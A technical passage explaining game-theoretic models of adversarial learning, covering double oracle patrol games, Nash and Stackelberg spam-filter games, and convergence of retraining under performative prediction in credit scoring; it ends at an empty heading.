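All these methods must handle the full list of options, which for patrols can be enormous. Ten guards and a hundred targets allow about 17 trillion assignments. The double oracle method, which McMahan, Gordon and Blum introduced in 2003, avoids writing them all out. It starts with a short list of options for each side and solves the game restricted to those lists. It then finds each side's best response, from all its options, to the other's equilibrium strategy. If a response does better than the current solution, the method adds it to that side's list and repeats the process. It stops when neither side has a better response.

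The earlier example can be extended with a third target worth 0.5, with both sides' lists initially containing only target 1. The attacker's best response to a guard who is always at target 1 is to attack target 2, so target 2 joins the attacker's list. The guard's best response to that attack is to cover target 2, which then joins the guard's list. The restricted game now has targets worth 3 and 1, and its solution gives the attacker 0.75. Attacking the third target would yield only 0.5, and the guard would gain nothing by covering it, so the method stops with an exact equilibrium of the full game, as it would after the same number of steps with a thousand more targets worth 0.5.

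In a finite game the method must stop, because the lists cannot grow beyond the full sets of options, though in the worst case they include every option. Unlike alternating best response, it keeps every earlier move on the list and responds to an equilibrium mixture of them, so it cannot get stuck repeating the same cycle. The final check measures exploitability in the full game, provided the best responses are exact. If a search misses a profitable attack, the lists stop growing too early and the guard is left with a patrol that an attacker can still beat.

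## Spam filters with convex costs: conditions for a single equilibrium

Nash's theorem for finite games applies to a patrol game, where both sides choose from finite lists, but not to spam filtering, where the filter is a set of numerical weights and senders can reword a message in endlessly many ways. In *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012) found conditions under which a spam-filtering game has exactly one Nash equilibrium, and they tested the resulting filters on real mail.

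### What the filter and the senders pay

The defender is an email provider. Its filter turns each message into a vector $x$, for example with a 1 for every word the message contains and a 0 for every other word. It blocks the message if the score $w\cdot x$ is positive, where $w$ is a vector of weights. The attacker stands for everyone who sends mail, honest or not. It replaces each of the $n$ training messages $x_1,\dots,x_n$ with an altered version $\tilde x_i$, which represents how people will write such messages in future. It cannot change the label $y_i$, which is 1 for spam and −1 for wanted mail.

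Both sides have costs, which they try to minimise. In the version called Nash logistic regression the costs are

$$C_D = \sum_i c^D_i \log\!\big(1+e^{-y_i\, w\cdot \tilde x_i}\big) + \frac{\rho_D}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2, \qquad C_A = \sum_i c^A_i \log\!\big(1+e^{\,w\cdot \tilde x_i}\big) + \frac{\rho_A}{2n}\sum_i \lVert \tilde x_i - x_i\rVert^2 .$$

The defender's first term grows when the filter is confidently wrong, and the attacker's grows when the filter blocks its messages, whatever their label. The second terms are regularisers, which penalise extreme choices. The defender's regulariser penalises large weights. The attacker's penalises altering mail, with a strength set by $\rho_A$, because spam with too many changed words no longer works as an advertisement. The factors $c_i$, which sum to 1 for each side, let some messages count more than others.

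The game is not zero-sum. On wanted mail the two losses are identical, since neither the provider nor an honest sender wants the filter to block an invoice. On spam the interests conflict, but each side also incurs a penalty that does not benefit the other, and the two may value the same message differently. Brückner and colleagues point out that a fraudster's profit from stolen account details is not simply the reverse of a provider's aim, which is to catch spam with almost no false alarms. A filter built for a zero-sum game would guard against attacks that no profit-seeking sender would bother to make.

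### Why an equilibrium exists

The existence theorem requires each loss to be convex in the score and each regulariser to be strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least some fixed amount everywhere. Each side's set of possible choices must also be convex and compact, which here means closed and bounded.

Strong convexity gives each side exactly one best response, which changes continuously with the other side's choice. The sets of choices are bounded, so best responses are too. The map from a pair of choices to the pair of best responses is therefore continuous and stays within a compact convex set, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which Nash used for mixed strategies, guarantees a pair that the map leaves unchanged. That pair is an equilibrium in pure strategies, so the provider doesn't need to choose its filter at random.

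The requirement that the attacker's choices form a convex set is awkward for email. A message either contains a word or it doesn't, but a convex set has to include everything in between. Brückner and colleagues let the attacker use these in-between messages. They think this typically makes the filter more defensive than necessary, but less defensive than one designed for the worst case.

### Why there may be several

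Wanted mail can create several equilibria, because the sender and the filter both want it to get a negative score and have to coordinate to achieve this. Suppose the training set is a single wanted message with one feature, which starts at $x=0$ and can move either way, and let $\rho_D=\rho_A=1/4$. Then $w=1.05$, $x=-1.05$ and $w=-1.05$, $x=1.05$ are both Nash equilibria with a negative score. The pair $w=x=0$ is also a Nash equilibrium.

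Each side's cost is 0.42 at either of the coordinated equilibria. If the filter follows one equilibrium and the sender follows the other, the message gets a positive score, the filter blocks it, and each side's cost is 1.52. Players can safely choose strategies from different equilibria in a zero-sum game, but not in this one. Brückner and colleagues note that in general such a mismatch can make both sides' costs arbitrarily high, so they regard playing a Nash strategy as rational only if the equilibrium is unique.

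### Rosen's condition

To prove uniqueness, they use the stronger requirement from Rosen's 1965 paper. Write $u=(w,\tilde x)$ for a pair of choices, and let $g(u)$ list the slope of each player's cost in that player's own choice. Rosen's condition is that

$$\big(g(u)-g(u')\big)\cdot(u-u') > 0$$

for any two different pairs $u$ and $u'$. Rosen also allows a fixed positive weight on each player's slopes, which helps when the two sides value messages differently.

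The condition rules out a second equilibrium. If $u$ is an equilibrium, no player can lower its cost by moving towards $u'$, so $g(u)\cdot(u'-u)\ge 0$. If $u'$ is a second equilibrium, then $g(u')\cdot(u-u')\ge 0$. Adding the two inequalities gives $(g(u)-g(u'))\cdot(u-u')\le 0$, which contradicts the condition.

In practice one checks the matrix $J$ of derivatives of $g$. Rosen's condition holds if $J$ is positive definite everywhere, meaning that $v^\top J v>0$ for every nonzero vector $v$. With one message and one feature, let $\ell_D'$ and $\ell_A'$ be the slopes of the two losses in the score, and suppose that both losses have the same second derivative $h$. Then

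$$J = h\begin{pmatrix} x^2 & xw\\ xw & w^2\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}\rho_D & \ell_D'\\ \ell_A' & \rho_A\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first matrix contributes $h(xv_1+wv_2)^2$, which is never negative. We can factor out $h$ only if the losses have equal curvature. Logistic losses meet this condition because they are identical on wanted mail and differ on spam by the score, which is linear and so has no curvature.

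The second matrix is positive definite if

$$\rho_D\,\rho_A > \left(\frac{\ell_D'+\ell_A'}{2}\right)^2 .$$

Logistic slopes always lie between −1 and 1, so the right-hand side is below 1 and a product $\rho_D\rho_A$ of at least 1 is enough. For $n$ messages with many features, Brückner and colleagues prove that Nash logistic regression has a unique equilibrium if

$$\rho_D\,\rho_A \ \ge\ n\sum_i c^D_i c^A_i .$$

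With equal weights, $c_i=1/n$ for both sides, the condition again becomes $\rho_D\rho_A\ge 1$. The bound rises if both sides put most of their weight on the same few messages and falls if they put it on different ones. The easier it is to alter mail, the more strongly the provider has to regularise its filter to meet the condition.

The same theorem covers a Nash version of the support vector machine, a standard classifier trained to leave a margin between the two classes. Its usual loss has a kink, where the second derivative doesn't exist, so Brückner and colleagues replaced the kink with a piece of a cosine curve.

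The bound is sufficient for a single equilibrium but not necessary. The average slope gets close to 1 only for a wanted message that the filter confidently treats as spam. For spam, and for wanted mail that the filter passes, the slope's magnitude never exceeds 1/2, so these messages would require a product of only about 1/4. In the example with one wanted message, the extra equilibria appear only when the product falls below 1/4.

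Rosen's condition also does not guarantee that retraining will reach the equilibrium. At $d=0.5$, alternating best responses cycle in the effort game, but the game still satisfies the condition because the cross terms in $J$, −1 and 1, cancel in $v^\top Jv$.

### A mistake in the first proof

*Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2009) had already stated conditions for a unique equilibrium, but Kanzow later found a flaw in the proof. The 2012 paper, which he co-wrote, explains the flaw. The proof split $J$ into two matrices, showed that all the eigenvalues of each had positive real parts, and concluded that their sum was positive definite, which does not follow.

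A small example shows what goes wrong. The matrices

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&4\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{and}\quad\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\4&1\end{pmatrix}$$

have only the eigenvalue 1, but their sum has eigenvalues 6 and −2. Even a single matrix with positive eigenvalues need not be positive definite unless it is symmetric. For the left-hand matrix and $v=(1,-1)$, $v^\top Jv$ is −2.

The repaired proof splits $J$ into three parts and relies throughout on definiteness, which is preserved when matrices are added. The part containing the curvatures is positive semidefinite if the two losses have equal curvature. The part containing the slopes is positive definite if the joint regularisation is strong enough. The third part, which contains the rest of the regularisers, is positive semidefinite if both sides weight each message equally or if the penalty for altering one message doesn't depend on the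 others. The squared distance in $C_A$ meets this last condition.

### Computing the equilibrium

Brückner and colleagues give two methods for finding the equilibrium. One uses the Nikaido–Isoda function, which compares the current pair of choices with an alternative pair and adds up how much each player would gain by switching alone. When messages are weighted equally, the function's largest value over all alternatives is the exploitability of the current pair. The method tries to bring this maximum down to zero.

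The method computes both players' best responses and moves part of the way towards them. If $J$ is positive definite, a short enough step always lowers the maximum, so a line search tries shorter and shorter steps until one lowers it sufficiently. In the effort game with $d=0.5$, away from the limits on effort, exploitability doubles if both players move all the way to their best responses at once, but falls by 28 per cent if they move a fifth of the way.

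The other method, extragradient, avoids computing best responses. Each player takes a trial step down its own cost slope, then returns to its starting point and takes the real step using the slopes measured at the trial point. For example, suppose one player chooses $x$ to minimise $xy$ and the other chooses $y$ to maximise it, so the equilibrium is $(0,0)$. From $(1,0)$, an ordinary step of size 0.5 leads to $(1, 0.5)$, which is further from the equilibrium. Extragradient uses the slopes at that point to step from $(1,0)$ to $(0.75, 0.5)$, which reduces the distance from the equilibrium from 1 to 0.90. Under Rosen's condition, the version used for the spam game, which also adjusts its step sizes and keeps choices within their limits, converges to the unique equilibrium.

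Line search usually needs only a few rounds, but each involves solving several optimisation problems, and the total time was up to 150 times that of training an ordinary filter. Each round of extragradient takes little computation, but the method often needs thousands of rounds. Neither method was clearly faster. Both require the provider to know the senders' costs, because it computes the equilibrium before any mail arrives.

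### Does the bound matter in practice?

To test the bound, Brückner and colleagues drew 400 emails at random, ran extragradient from a random starting point, and ran line search on the same emails from a different starting point. They repeated this 10 times for each setting of the two regularisation parameters. If there is only one equilibrium, both methods should end at the same filter.

The runs agreed whenever the product $\rho_D\rho_A$ was 1 or 2, with differences no larger than rounding error. They also agreed when it was 1/2 or 1/4, even though these values miss the bound by up to a factor of 4. With still weaker regularisation, some runs failed to converge or reached different equilibria.

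It is unclear exactly how weak that was. The 2012 paper's text gives the two largest violations as factors of 8 and 16, but its figure legend labels the curves $2^{-4}$ and $2^{-6}$, which means 16 and 64. The August 2011 preprint by Brückner and colleagues and Brückner's doctoral thesis, *Prediction Games* (2012), have the same mismatch. The legend is probably right, since these two labels follow the same pattern as those of the other curves, whose factors match the text. On either reading, all runs agreed at a factor of 4 and some went wrong at 16.

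A provider would also have trouble checking the bound, because it depends on $\rho_A$, the weight senders give to leaving their mail unaltered. Brückner and colleagues tried to estimate $\rho_A$ from the newest part of their training data, but changing it hardly affected the results on that data. They set it to 8 for Nash logistic regression, so the guarantee requires $\rho_D\ge 1/8$. Some of their experiments fall outside the guarantee. When they measured how many words the senders change, they fixed $\rho_D$ at $1/n$, or 1/400, and varied $\rho_A$ between 1 and 100, so the product never exceeded 1/4.

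### Results on four mail collections

The filters were tested on 169,612 messages from an email provider, 128,117 from mailing lists with spam added, 108,178 from the researchers' own mail, and 75,496 from a public test collection, TREC 2007. Each filter's score is its F-measure, which combines the share of blocked mail that is spam with the share of spam that the filter blocks. A perfect filter scores 1.

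In one experiment, Brückner and colleagues computed how senders would alter their mail at the Nash equilibrium. They compared ordinary logistic regression with the Nash version on both the original and the altered messages.

| Collection | Original mail, ordinary filter | Original mail, Nash filter | Altered mail, ordinary filter | Altered mail, Nash filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email provider | 0.957 | 0.924 | 0.912 | 0.925 |
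| Mailing lists | 0.987 | 0.984 | 0.958 | 0.976 |
| Private | 0.961 | 0.944 | 0.903 | 0.912 |
| TREC 2007 | 0.980 | 0.979 | 0.955 | 0.961 |

The Nash filter does better on altered mail in every collection, but it sometimes does much worse on unaltered mail. On the provider's mail it gains 0.013 if senders adapt and loses 0.033 if they don't, so it is better on average only if the chance of adaptation is above about 70 per cent. On the mailing lists the threshold is about 14 per cent.

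In a more realistic experiment, filters were trained on old mail and tested on all later mail. Each filter was trained 20 times, each time on 200 spam and 200 wanted messages. The later mail was divided into 20 successive periods per collection, giving 80 comparisons between any two methods. Nash logistic regression was significantly better than the ordinary version in 59 comparisons and significantly worse in 5. The Nash support vector machine beat its ordinary counterpart 65 times and lost twice. Both Nash filters also did much better than a worst-case filter designed for an attacker who deletes up to 25 words per message. Each won 57 comparisons against it, while Nash logistic regression lost 5 and the Nash support vector machine lost 3.

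The advantage was small on TREC 2007, which covers only a few months, and it shrank as the training sets grew. Tests on old spam also cannot show whether the game settles, because the spammers of 2007 were trying to get past other filters and none of them responded to a Nash filter. The wins show that these filters cope better with mail that has changed over time, but the mail may have changed for reasons other than evasion.

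### Publishing the filter first

A sender who can test messages against a filter before a campaign is closer to a Stackelberg follower. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, give the defender the first move and use the pessimistic tie rule:

$$\min_w\ \max_{\tilde x\in B_A(w)} C_D(w,\tilde x),$$

where $B_A(w)$ is the set of alterations that minimise the senders' cost against $w$. This is a bilevel problem, an optimisation problem that contains another one among its constraints. Such problems are NP-hard even when every cost and constraint is linear, so no known method solves all of them efficiently.

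The price for altering mail simplifies this one considerably. Only a change along $w$ affects a message's score, and a change in any other direction costs the sender something for nothing. The best response therefore has the form $\tilde x_i = x_i+\tau_i w$, with a single number $\tau_i$ for each message. With logistic loss and equal weights,

$$\tau_i = -\frac{1}{\rho_A}\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{-w\cdot\tilde x_i}} .$$

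Senders shift a message by almost $w/\rho_A$ if it still has a high score after alteration, and hardly at all if it passes the filter easily. In the experiments with $\rho_A=16$, they added about 10 words to each spam message and deleted about 12, but changed well under one word in the average legitimate message.

Because each message has just one best response in this representation, the tie rule no longer matters, and the bilevel problem becomes an ordinary optimization problem in $w$ and the $\tau_i$. It is still not convex, and standard solvers find only a local optimum. If there are several Stackelberg equilibria, the defender can use any of them because they all give it the same objective value, but a solver that stops at a local optimum may not find one.

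Brückner and Scheffer compared three versions with the 2009 form of Nash logistic regression, again over 80 test periods. The version with logistic loss for the senders won in 16 periods, lost in 14 and did not differ significantly in the other 50. The version with linear loss for the senders won in 17 and lost in 33. The worst-case version, in which the senders' loss is the negative of the defender's, won in 2 and lost in 57. On this mail, who moves first mattered much less than whether the game was zero-sum.

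Later work removed the local-optimum problem for one kind of loss. Suppose both sides have squared losses, with the defender wanting message $i$ to score $y_i$ and the sender wanting it to score $t_i$. If altering mail has price $\gamma$ per unit of squared distance, the score after the sender's best response is

$$\frac{w\cdot x_i + t_i\lVert w\rVert^2/\gamma}{1+\lVert w\rVert^2/\gamma}.$$

Substituting this into the defender's cost leaves a problem in $w$ alone, which is still not convex. Bishop, Tran-Thanh and Gerding showed in 2020 that its global optimum can be computed in polynomial time, and in 2022 Wang and colleagues turned it into a least-squares problem on a sphere, which is much faster to solve. Squared loss is better suited to predicting quantities than to filtering spam, because it penalises a sender whose message passes the filter more easily than intended.

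Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2024), in *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation*, drop the assumptions that made the 2011 problem manageable. Their attacker chooses a probability distribution over words and draws new messages from it, with no penalty for departing from old ones. The attacker's problem need not be convex and may have several best solutions, so the pessimistic rule matters again. Benfield and colleagues replace the convexity conditions with the requirement that the attacker's cost be as low as possible given the filter, and solve the resulting system of equations numerically. They report more accurate predictions than the 2011 method on later spam and fake reviews. But without convexity, solving such equations does not in general guarantee a global optimum, so better predictions are not evidence that the method has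 found a Stackelberg equilibrium.

### Which order of play fits spam?

Brückner and his co-authors objected to the Nash model in their 2011 paper because senders can probe a filter, but in their 2012 paper they argued that the Stackelberg model is usually too pessimistic because providers do not publish full details of their defences. Brückner resolves this conflict in his thesis by distinguishing three kinds of filtering.

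A provider that checks its own customers' outgoing mail plays something like a simultaneous game. A spammer who guesses wrong is likely to lose the account before trying again, and a provider that lets spam out may have its servers blocked by others. A security company that releases a new filter for people's computers at regular intervals moves first, since spammers can study each release until the next one. A provider that sorts incoming mail can sometimes move second, because its filter can learn from messages that arrive overnight before their recipients log in, though without knowing which are spam. In Brückner's tests, methods designed for this case hardly improved on ordinary filters. Several other researchers also have the sender move first, and some use genetic search to look for the equilibrium.

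Brückner treats the contest as a series of separate games, in which each side minimises its cost for the current round only. This is reasonable for a single round, because spammers rent networks of hijacked computers by the campaign and want each campaign to make a profit, and a provider can't let a filter fail today to learn something for next year. But it leaves open whether the rounds converge. Nightly retraining involves no commitment, so the Stackelberg solution suits it poorly, even if spammers can probe every filter. The Stackelberg solution makes more sense for a filter that stays fixed for months, because spammers have time to adapt and the provider can't respond until the next release.

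## Credit scoring with repeated retraining: when retraining converges

A lender that scores loan applicants has much the same problem as an email provider that filters spam. Applicants learn which features raise their scores and change them, the lender retrains on the changed data, and the applicants adjust again. The lender is the defender and the applicants are the attackers, though most of them don't intend to harm the lender. Research on credit scoring has identified a condition, missing from the spam-filter models, under which retraining after every round converges.

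### Applicants who know the score

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models a single round as a Stackelberg game in which the lender, as defender, leads by publishing a classifier $f$ that gives each applicant 1 for acceptance or −1 for rejection. An applicant with features $x$ can change them to $y$ at a cost $c(x,y)$, and their payoff is then $f(y)-c(x,y)$. The lender's payoff is the probability that its decision is right for the applicant's original features. Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so an applicant who would otherwise be rejected changes features only if the change costs less than 2.

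Suppose the lender wants to accept everyone whose true score is above 600, and each extra point costs an applicant 0.02. Applicants will raise their scores by up to 100 points to be accepted, so the lender should set its cut-off at 700. Everyone above 600 then reaches 700, and nobody else tries. The lender makes no mistakes, but good applicants between 600 and 700 bear the cost of raising their scores without revealing anything new about their finances. Retraining can undo this because, once applicants have moved, the data contain nobody between 600 and 700, and a support vector machine would put the new cut-off at 650, in the middle of the gap. Applicants with true scores just above 550 could then get in.

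The cost in this example is a term for the final score minus a term for the original one. For such costs, Hardt and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that learns a nearly optimal classifier from labelled examples. For general costs, even approximating the best payoff is NP-hard. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, and it beat a standard support vector machine even when there was little gaming and the assumed costs were only roughly right. But a lender must know those costs to use the method, whereas a lender that retrains needs only the latest data.

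### The convergence theorem

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, leave the applicants' payoffs out of the model and describe only how the data respond. Let $\theta$ be the model's parameters and $z$ one example, such as an applicant's features and whether the loan went bad. Let $\ell(z;\theta)$ be the model's loss on that example, and $D(\theta)$ the distribution of examples that results from deploying $\theta$. Retraining then means

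$$\theta_{t+1}=G(\theta_t)=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

A model is performatively stable if retraining leaves it unchanged, so that $G(\theta)=\theta$. The convergence theorem makes three assumptions.

- The loss is $\gamma$-strongly convex in $\theta$, with a curvature of at least $\gamma$ for every example.
- The loss is $\beta$-smooth. Its gradient in $\theta$ changes by at most $\beta$ times the distance that either $\theta$ or $z$ moves.
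- The population is $\varepsilon$-sensitive, meaning that $W_1(D(\theta),D(\theta'))\le\varepsilon\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert$ for any two models. Here $W_1$ is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that examples must move to turn one distribution into the other.

Under these assumptions

$$\lVert G(\theta)-G(\theta')\rVert\ \le\ \frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\,\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert .$$

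If $\varepsilon<\gamma/\beta$, there is exactly one stable model, and retraining converges to it from any starting point. Each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$, so convergence is linear.

The ratio $\beta\varepsilon/\gamma$ comes from comparing two models a distance $r$ apart. The data the population produces in response to each differ by at most $\varepsilon r$ on average, so the slopes of the expected losses differ by at most $\beta\varepsilon r$. Each unit that $\theta$ moves changes the slope by at least $\gamma$, so retraining on the two sets of data gives models at most $\beta\varepsilon r/\gamma$ apart. Requiring the ratio to be below 1 is the slope condition for alternating best response, with $\varepsilon$ limiting the population's response and $\beta/\gamma$ limiting the model's. Because these limits hold everywhere, convergence doesn't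 depend on starting near the stable point.

The theorem also assumes that deploying the same model twice produces the same distribution, so it does not cover applicants who take several rounds to learn how the score works.

### One parameter, two kinds of response

A model with a single parameter shows both outcomes. Let the loss be $(z-\theta)^2/2+\theta^2/4$, and let $z$ have mean $1+e\theta$, where $e$ sets how strongly the data follow the model. Setting the expected gradient to zero gives the retraining rule

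$$\theta_{t+1}=\tfrac{2}{3}\,(1+e\,\theta_t).$$

Starting from $\theta=0$, retraining with $e=0.5$ gives 0.67, 0.89, 0.96 and 0.99, and converges to 1. With $e=-2$, it gives 0.67, −0.22, 0.96 and −0.62, and the swings keep growing. A stable model also exists for $e=-2$, at $\theta=0.29$, but each round of retraining multiplies the distance from it by 4/3.

Retraining in this example converges exactly when $|e|<1.5$. The original theorem guarantees convergence only for $|e|<1$, because the gradient changes by 1.5 per unit of $\theta$, which makes $\beta$ as large as $\gamma$. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) states a version of the theorem that assumes smoothness only in $z$, so $\beta=1$ and the guarantee matches the true limit.

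The theorem's condition depends on the size of the response but not its direction. With $e=-2$ the data move against the model, and a lender can stop the swings by retraining more cautiously. Moving only halfway to the retrained model gives the sequence 0, 0.33, 0.28, 0.29. Retraining on all past data instead of just the latest round gives 0, 0.67, 0.22, 0.27, 0.28, much as fictitious play reduces the swings in a patrol. With $e=2$ the data move with the model, retraining diverges through 0.67, 1.56 and 2.74, and neither remedy stops it.

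### Why the theorem needs each assumption

Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining may not converge if any one of the three assumptions fails. Without strong convexity, it can fail to converge however weakly the population responds. Take the loss $\beta y\theta$ with $\theta$ between −1 and 1, and let the outcome be $y=\varepsilon\theta$. If $\theta$ is positive, so is $y$, and the best reply is $\theta=-1$. That makes $y$ negative, so the best reply becomes $\theta=1$, and the model alternates between −1 and 1 forever. Strong convexity prevents such jumps because it makes the loss rise quickly away from its minimum, so a small change in the data moves the minimum only slightly.

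The smoothness condition rules out kinks in the loss, which can keep retraining from converging. Their example adds a large multiple of $\max(-1,y\theta)$ to the penalty $\gamma(\theta-1)^2/2$, again with $y=\varepsilon\theta$. For $\varepsilon=0.1$, a model at $\theta=2$ gives $y=0.2$, and retraining moves it to the kink at $\theta=-5$. This gives $y=-0.5$, and retraining moves the model back to $\theta=2$, so it alternates between the two values indefinitely.

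When sensitivity equals the limit, a stable model may not exist. In the one-parameter example with $e=1.5$, $\theta$ rises by 2/3 every round, so retraining never converges.

A response that jumps has no finite $\varepsilon$. Suppose the loss is $(y-\theta)^2$, with $\theta$ between 0 and 1, and the outcome $y$ is 1 if $\theta\le 1/2$ and 0 otherwise. No model is stable, and retraining alternates between 0 and 1. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, describe a real case in Wisconsin, where public schools give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cut-off, and graduation rates jump at the cut-off. A lender that charges more below a certain score could easily create a similar jump in defaults.

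### The test on credit data

Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on a public credit dataset of 18,357 people, 45 per cent of whom had defaulted. It records ten features per person, and they let applicants change three of them: the share of available credit in use, the number of open credit lines and the number of real estate loans. The lender used logistic regression. Each applicant traded a lower predicted risk of default against a quadratic cost of changing features, and the best response is

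$$x'_S=x_S-\varepsilon\,\theta_S ,$$

where $S$ marks the three changeable features. A larger $\varepsilon$ means that features are cheaper to change, and the same number is the sensitivity in the theorem.

The regulariser set $\gamma$ to $1000/18{,}357$, or about 0.054, and $\beta$ was at least 2, so the theorem guarantees convergence only for $\varepsilon$ below about 0.027. The experiments used values of 0.01, 1, 100 and 1,000, and only 0.01 is below that limit. Retraining converged within a few rounds for small values and diverged for large ones. In a version with two features, it converged close to the lender's optimum at $\varepsilon=25$ and oscillated at $\varepsilon=100$. If that version used the same regularisation, 25 is more than 900 times the limit for guaranteed convergence.

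That is far more slack than the spam-filter bound had. One likely reason is that $\gamma$ measures only the curvature that holds for every example, which comes from the regulariser, while the average loss over thousands of applicants curves more. So a lender that fails the condition can conclude very little from this about whether its retraining will converge.

The experiment does not show how real applicants behave, because only the starting data were real. The simulation assumed that everyone responds immediately and fully according to the formula, and that changing a feature never changes whether the person repays. It also treated the dataset as the entire population, which avoids sampling error. With finite samples, the 2020 guarantee requires a number of applicants per round that grows exponentially with the number of features.

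### Where retraining stops and what a leader would choose

The stable model is generally not the best one for the lender. A performatively optimal model minimises the loss on the data that it produces itself:

$$\theta_{PO}=\arg\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

In strategic classification, this is the Stackelberg equilibrium in which the defender moves first. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) matches stable models to Nash equilibria, since a stable model is a best response to the current data.

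In the one-parameter example with $e=0.5$, the stable model is 1 and its loss is 0.375, leaving aside the noise in $z$. The optimum is 0.667, with a loss of 0.333. Cutting $\theta$ from 1 to 0.667 reduces the loss because it also lowers the mean of $z$ from 1.5 to 1.33. If the mean stayed at 1.5, the same cut would raise the loss to 0.458. Retraining can't find the optimum because it treats the data as fixed. If a lender starts at the optimum and retrains, its model moves to 0.889 and then continues towards 1.

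Perdomo and colleagues prove that every stable model lies within $2L\varepsilon/\gamma$ of every optimum, where $L$ bounds how fast the loss changes with $z$. The lender therefore loses little by using a stable model when the response is weak (small $\varepsilon$) and regularisation is strong (large $\gamma$). Without these conditions, a stable model can be very bad. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can satisfy a demanding form of calibration on the outcomes it brings about and still have the highest possible loss.

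The optimal model is best for the lender, but applicants may have reason to dislike it. An example from Perdomo and colleagues can represent a lender whose predictions push up interest rates and so help to cause defaults. The model predicts default rates of $1/2+\theta$ and $1/2-\theta$ for two equally large groups, whose true rates are $1/2\pm(\mu+\varepsilon\theta)$. With $\mu=\varepsilon=0.2$ and squared loss, the stable model has $\theta=0.25$. It predicts that 75 per cent of the riskier group will default, and 75 per cent do. The optimal model has $\theta=0.33$. It predicts that 83 per cent of the riskier group will default, and 77 per cent do. The lender gains from exaggerating the difference between the groups because more extreme default rates make defaults easier to predict.

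### The faster side follows

The analysis so far assumes that applicants respond fully before the lender retrains. In *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) argue that this order depends on how often each side updates. A spam filter that stays fixed for months leads. But if the provider retrains every few hours and spammers change their messages weekly, the spammers lead, even though they appear to be reacting, because their results depend on how the filter adapts to the new messages.

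They prove convergence, on average over many rounds, both when the defender updates slowly and when it updates much faster than the applicants. A slow defender reaches the Stackelberg equilibrium in which it leads, provided its loss after the applicants' response is convex in the model. Ordinary retraining would not get it there, so the defender has to deploy slightly altered models, wait for the response to each, and move towards those with lower loss. In the example with $e=0.5$, a lender at the stable point could try $\theta=0.9$ and $\theta=1.1$, see losses of 0.354 and 0.404, and learn to lower $\theta$. A fast defender can train to its best response each time. The applicants then reach the equilibrium in which they lead, if in the long run they do as well as the best fixed choice.

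The defender may prefer to follow, as it did in the effort game. Zrnic and colleagues analyse a linear regression in which the true outcome is $x_0$ plus noise, the lender predicts $\theta x$, and applicants can raise $x$ by up to 2. If the lender leads, applicants use the full 2 for any positive $\theta$, so the lender sets $\theta$ at only 0.2. If applicants lead, they know that raising $x$ by $m$ will make the lender choose $\theta=1/(1+m^2)$. Their gain, $m/(1+m^2)$, is largest at $m=1$, so they raise $x$ by only 1.

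| Who leads | Applicants' shift | $\theta$ | Lender's loss above the noise | Applicants' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender | 2 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.4 |
| Applicants | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Both sides do better when the applicants lead. Zrnic and colleagues prove that in logistic regression, too, neither side does worse with this order, and in simulations of 50,000 rounds both often did strictly better. The advantage disappeared when applicants could make only small changes or when few of them had a reason to make any.

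I would not carry this result over to lending without care. The regression has no constant term. A lender whose model had one could subtract a shift that everyone makes. The analysis also treats the applicants as a single player. An applicant who holds back bears the whole loss and has almost no effect on the next model, so each would rather shift by 2 while the others shift by 1. The argument fits better where the other side can coordinate. Zrnic and colleagues mention ride-hailing drivers who log off together to trigger higher fares.

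### Strong responses and non-convex losses

When $\rho=\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ exceeds 1, retraining may fail to converge even though a stable model exists, and other methods may not do much better. Anagnostides and colleagues show that with $\rho$ only slightly above 1, finding a stable model can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general-sum game, even for squared loss and a linear response.

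Stronger regularisation raises $\gamma$ and can bring $\rho$ back below 1, but they warn that it may eliminate useful equilibria. In the one-parameter example with $e=-2$, replacing the penalty $\theta^2/4$ with $\theta^2$ makes retraining converge to 0.2. The data then have mean 0.6, so the prediction is off by 0.4, compared with 0.14 at the old stable point. However, *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) proves that suitably regularised or rescaled retraining can converge under strong responses if the data contain even a small signal that doesn't depend on the model.

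The original theorem does not cover neural networks because their losses are not convex. *Stochastic Optimization Schemes for Performative Prediction with Nonconvex Loss* (Li and Wai, 2024) gave the first convergence result for smooth non-convex losses, but with a weaker target, a model whose average gradient is close to zero on the data it produces. Such a model need not even be a local equilibrium. For example, the loss $(\theta^2-1)^2$ has zero gradient at $\theta=0$, yet any small change in $\theta$ lowers the loss. The paper's method, stochastic gradient descent with every update deployed at once, also leaves an error that depends on the noise in the gradients. Deploying only after several updates reduces this error.

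*SPRINT-SVRG* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) removes the noise term by periodically computing a full gradient and using it to correct the noisy ones. The error after $T$ steps falls like $1/T$ instead of $1/\sqrt T$, down to a remainder of order $\varepsilon^2+\varepsilon^4$, which is small only if the population responds weakly. Neural networks trained this way on credit and image data converged faster and more steadily than those trained with the plain method, though convergence here means only that the gradient shrinks.

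### Hostile applicants

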